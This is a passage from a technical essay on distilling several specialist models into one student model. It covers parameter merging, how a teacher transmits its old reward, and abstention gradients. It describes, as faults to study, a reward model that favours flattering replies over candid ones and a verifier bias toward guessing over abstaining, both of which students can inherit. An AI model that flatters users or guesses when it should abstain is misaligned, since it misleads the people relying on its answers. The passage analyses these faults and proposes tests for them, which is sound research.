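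When the specialists are close together, distillation may not be necessary. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites a study in which well-tuned SFT on teacher outputs matched on-policy distillation, and merging parameters recovered most of the gains. *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026) replaces the training with an exact calculation for each layer, provided the specialists share a base model. A designer can measure the overlap between specialists and test a simple merge before running distillation.

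### What a teacher passes on

Distillation is sometimes presented as a way to avoid conflicts between rewards, since each specialist trains on its own reward and the student never receives them all at once. But a specialist still carries the preferences of the reward that trained it. If reinforcement learning with reward r took the shared checkpoint π₀ to its theoretical optimum, the teacher satisfies

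log π_teacher(y) − log π₀(y) = r(y)/β − log Z

The left-hand side is the total advantage of response y when distillation begins from π₀. The student therefore receives the specialist's old reward, divided by β and shifted by a constant. Suppose the chat specialist's reward model scored a flattering reply 0.2 higher than a candid one, with a β of 0.1. The flattering reply's total advantage in distillation is 2 higher, even though the reward model is no longer running. Real specialists don't reach the optimum, and the student can also copy faults that they picked up through generalisation and that their reward never directly encouraged.

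Evidence from SFT makes it plausible that students inherit their teachers' faults. Engels and Nanda traced two of Gemini's faults largely to the teacher that wrote its training responses, and OpenAI found creature metaphors in the SFT data for a later model. The case is less certain for on-policy distillation. Yang and colleagues report benchmark scores for their student but don't test whether it inherited faults from its RLHF teacher. To test this directly, researchers could train one teacher on a reward with a known flaw, distil from it alongside sound teachers, and measure the flaw in the student inside and outside that teacher's domain.

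Keeping an outcome reward during distillation can correct some of a teacher's mistakes and let the student surpass it. If the outcome advantage has a weight of α, as in MiMo-V2-Flash, this is roughly the same as reinforcement learning with the teacher as the reference policy and a KL penalty coefficient of 1/α. But the outcome reward also brings back the verifier's biases, including its bias toward guessing over abstaining. These biases gain influence as training continues, because the teacher's advantage shrinks as the student comes to resemble the teacher, while GRPO keeps rescaling the outcome advantage to a similar size.

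A teacher may also be poor at restoring a behaviour that has almost disappeared. Suppose the teacher abstains on 90% of a set of questions and the student on 0.1%. Even with a full-vocabulary comparison, the gradient that encourages abstention is weighted by the student's probability of abstaining. This makes it about 70 times smaller than if the student abstained 30% of the time. SFT doesn't have this weakness, because its gradient depends on the difference between the two probabilities, which is close to 0.9 here. A short round of SFT on abstentions before distillation would make the student abstain often enough for the teacher to reinforce the behaviour.

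Before distilling, a designer should test every teacher on all the pipeline's goals, including those outside its domain. A mathematics teacher that never abstains is a poor choice for prompts that may be unanswerable, even if it is good at mathematics. If no existing teacher handles a type of borderline prompt well, the designer can train one on a reward that combines the goals, such as the NVIDIA reward that scores writing quality only for responses that meet every constraint. Someone then has to rank the goals before the student is trained on those prompts, instead of letting a domain label determine which goal takes priority.
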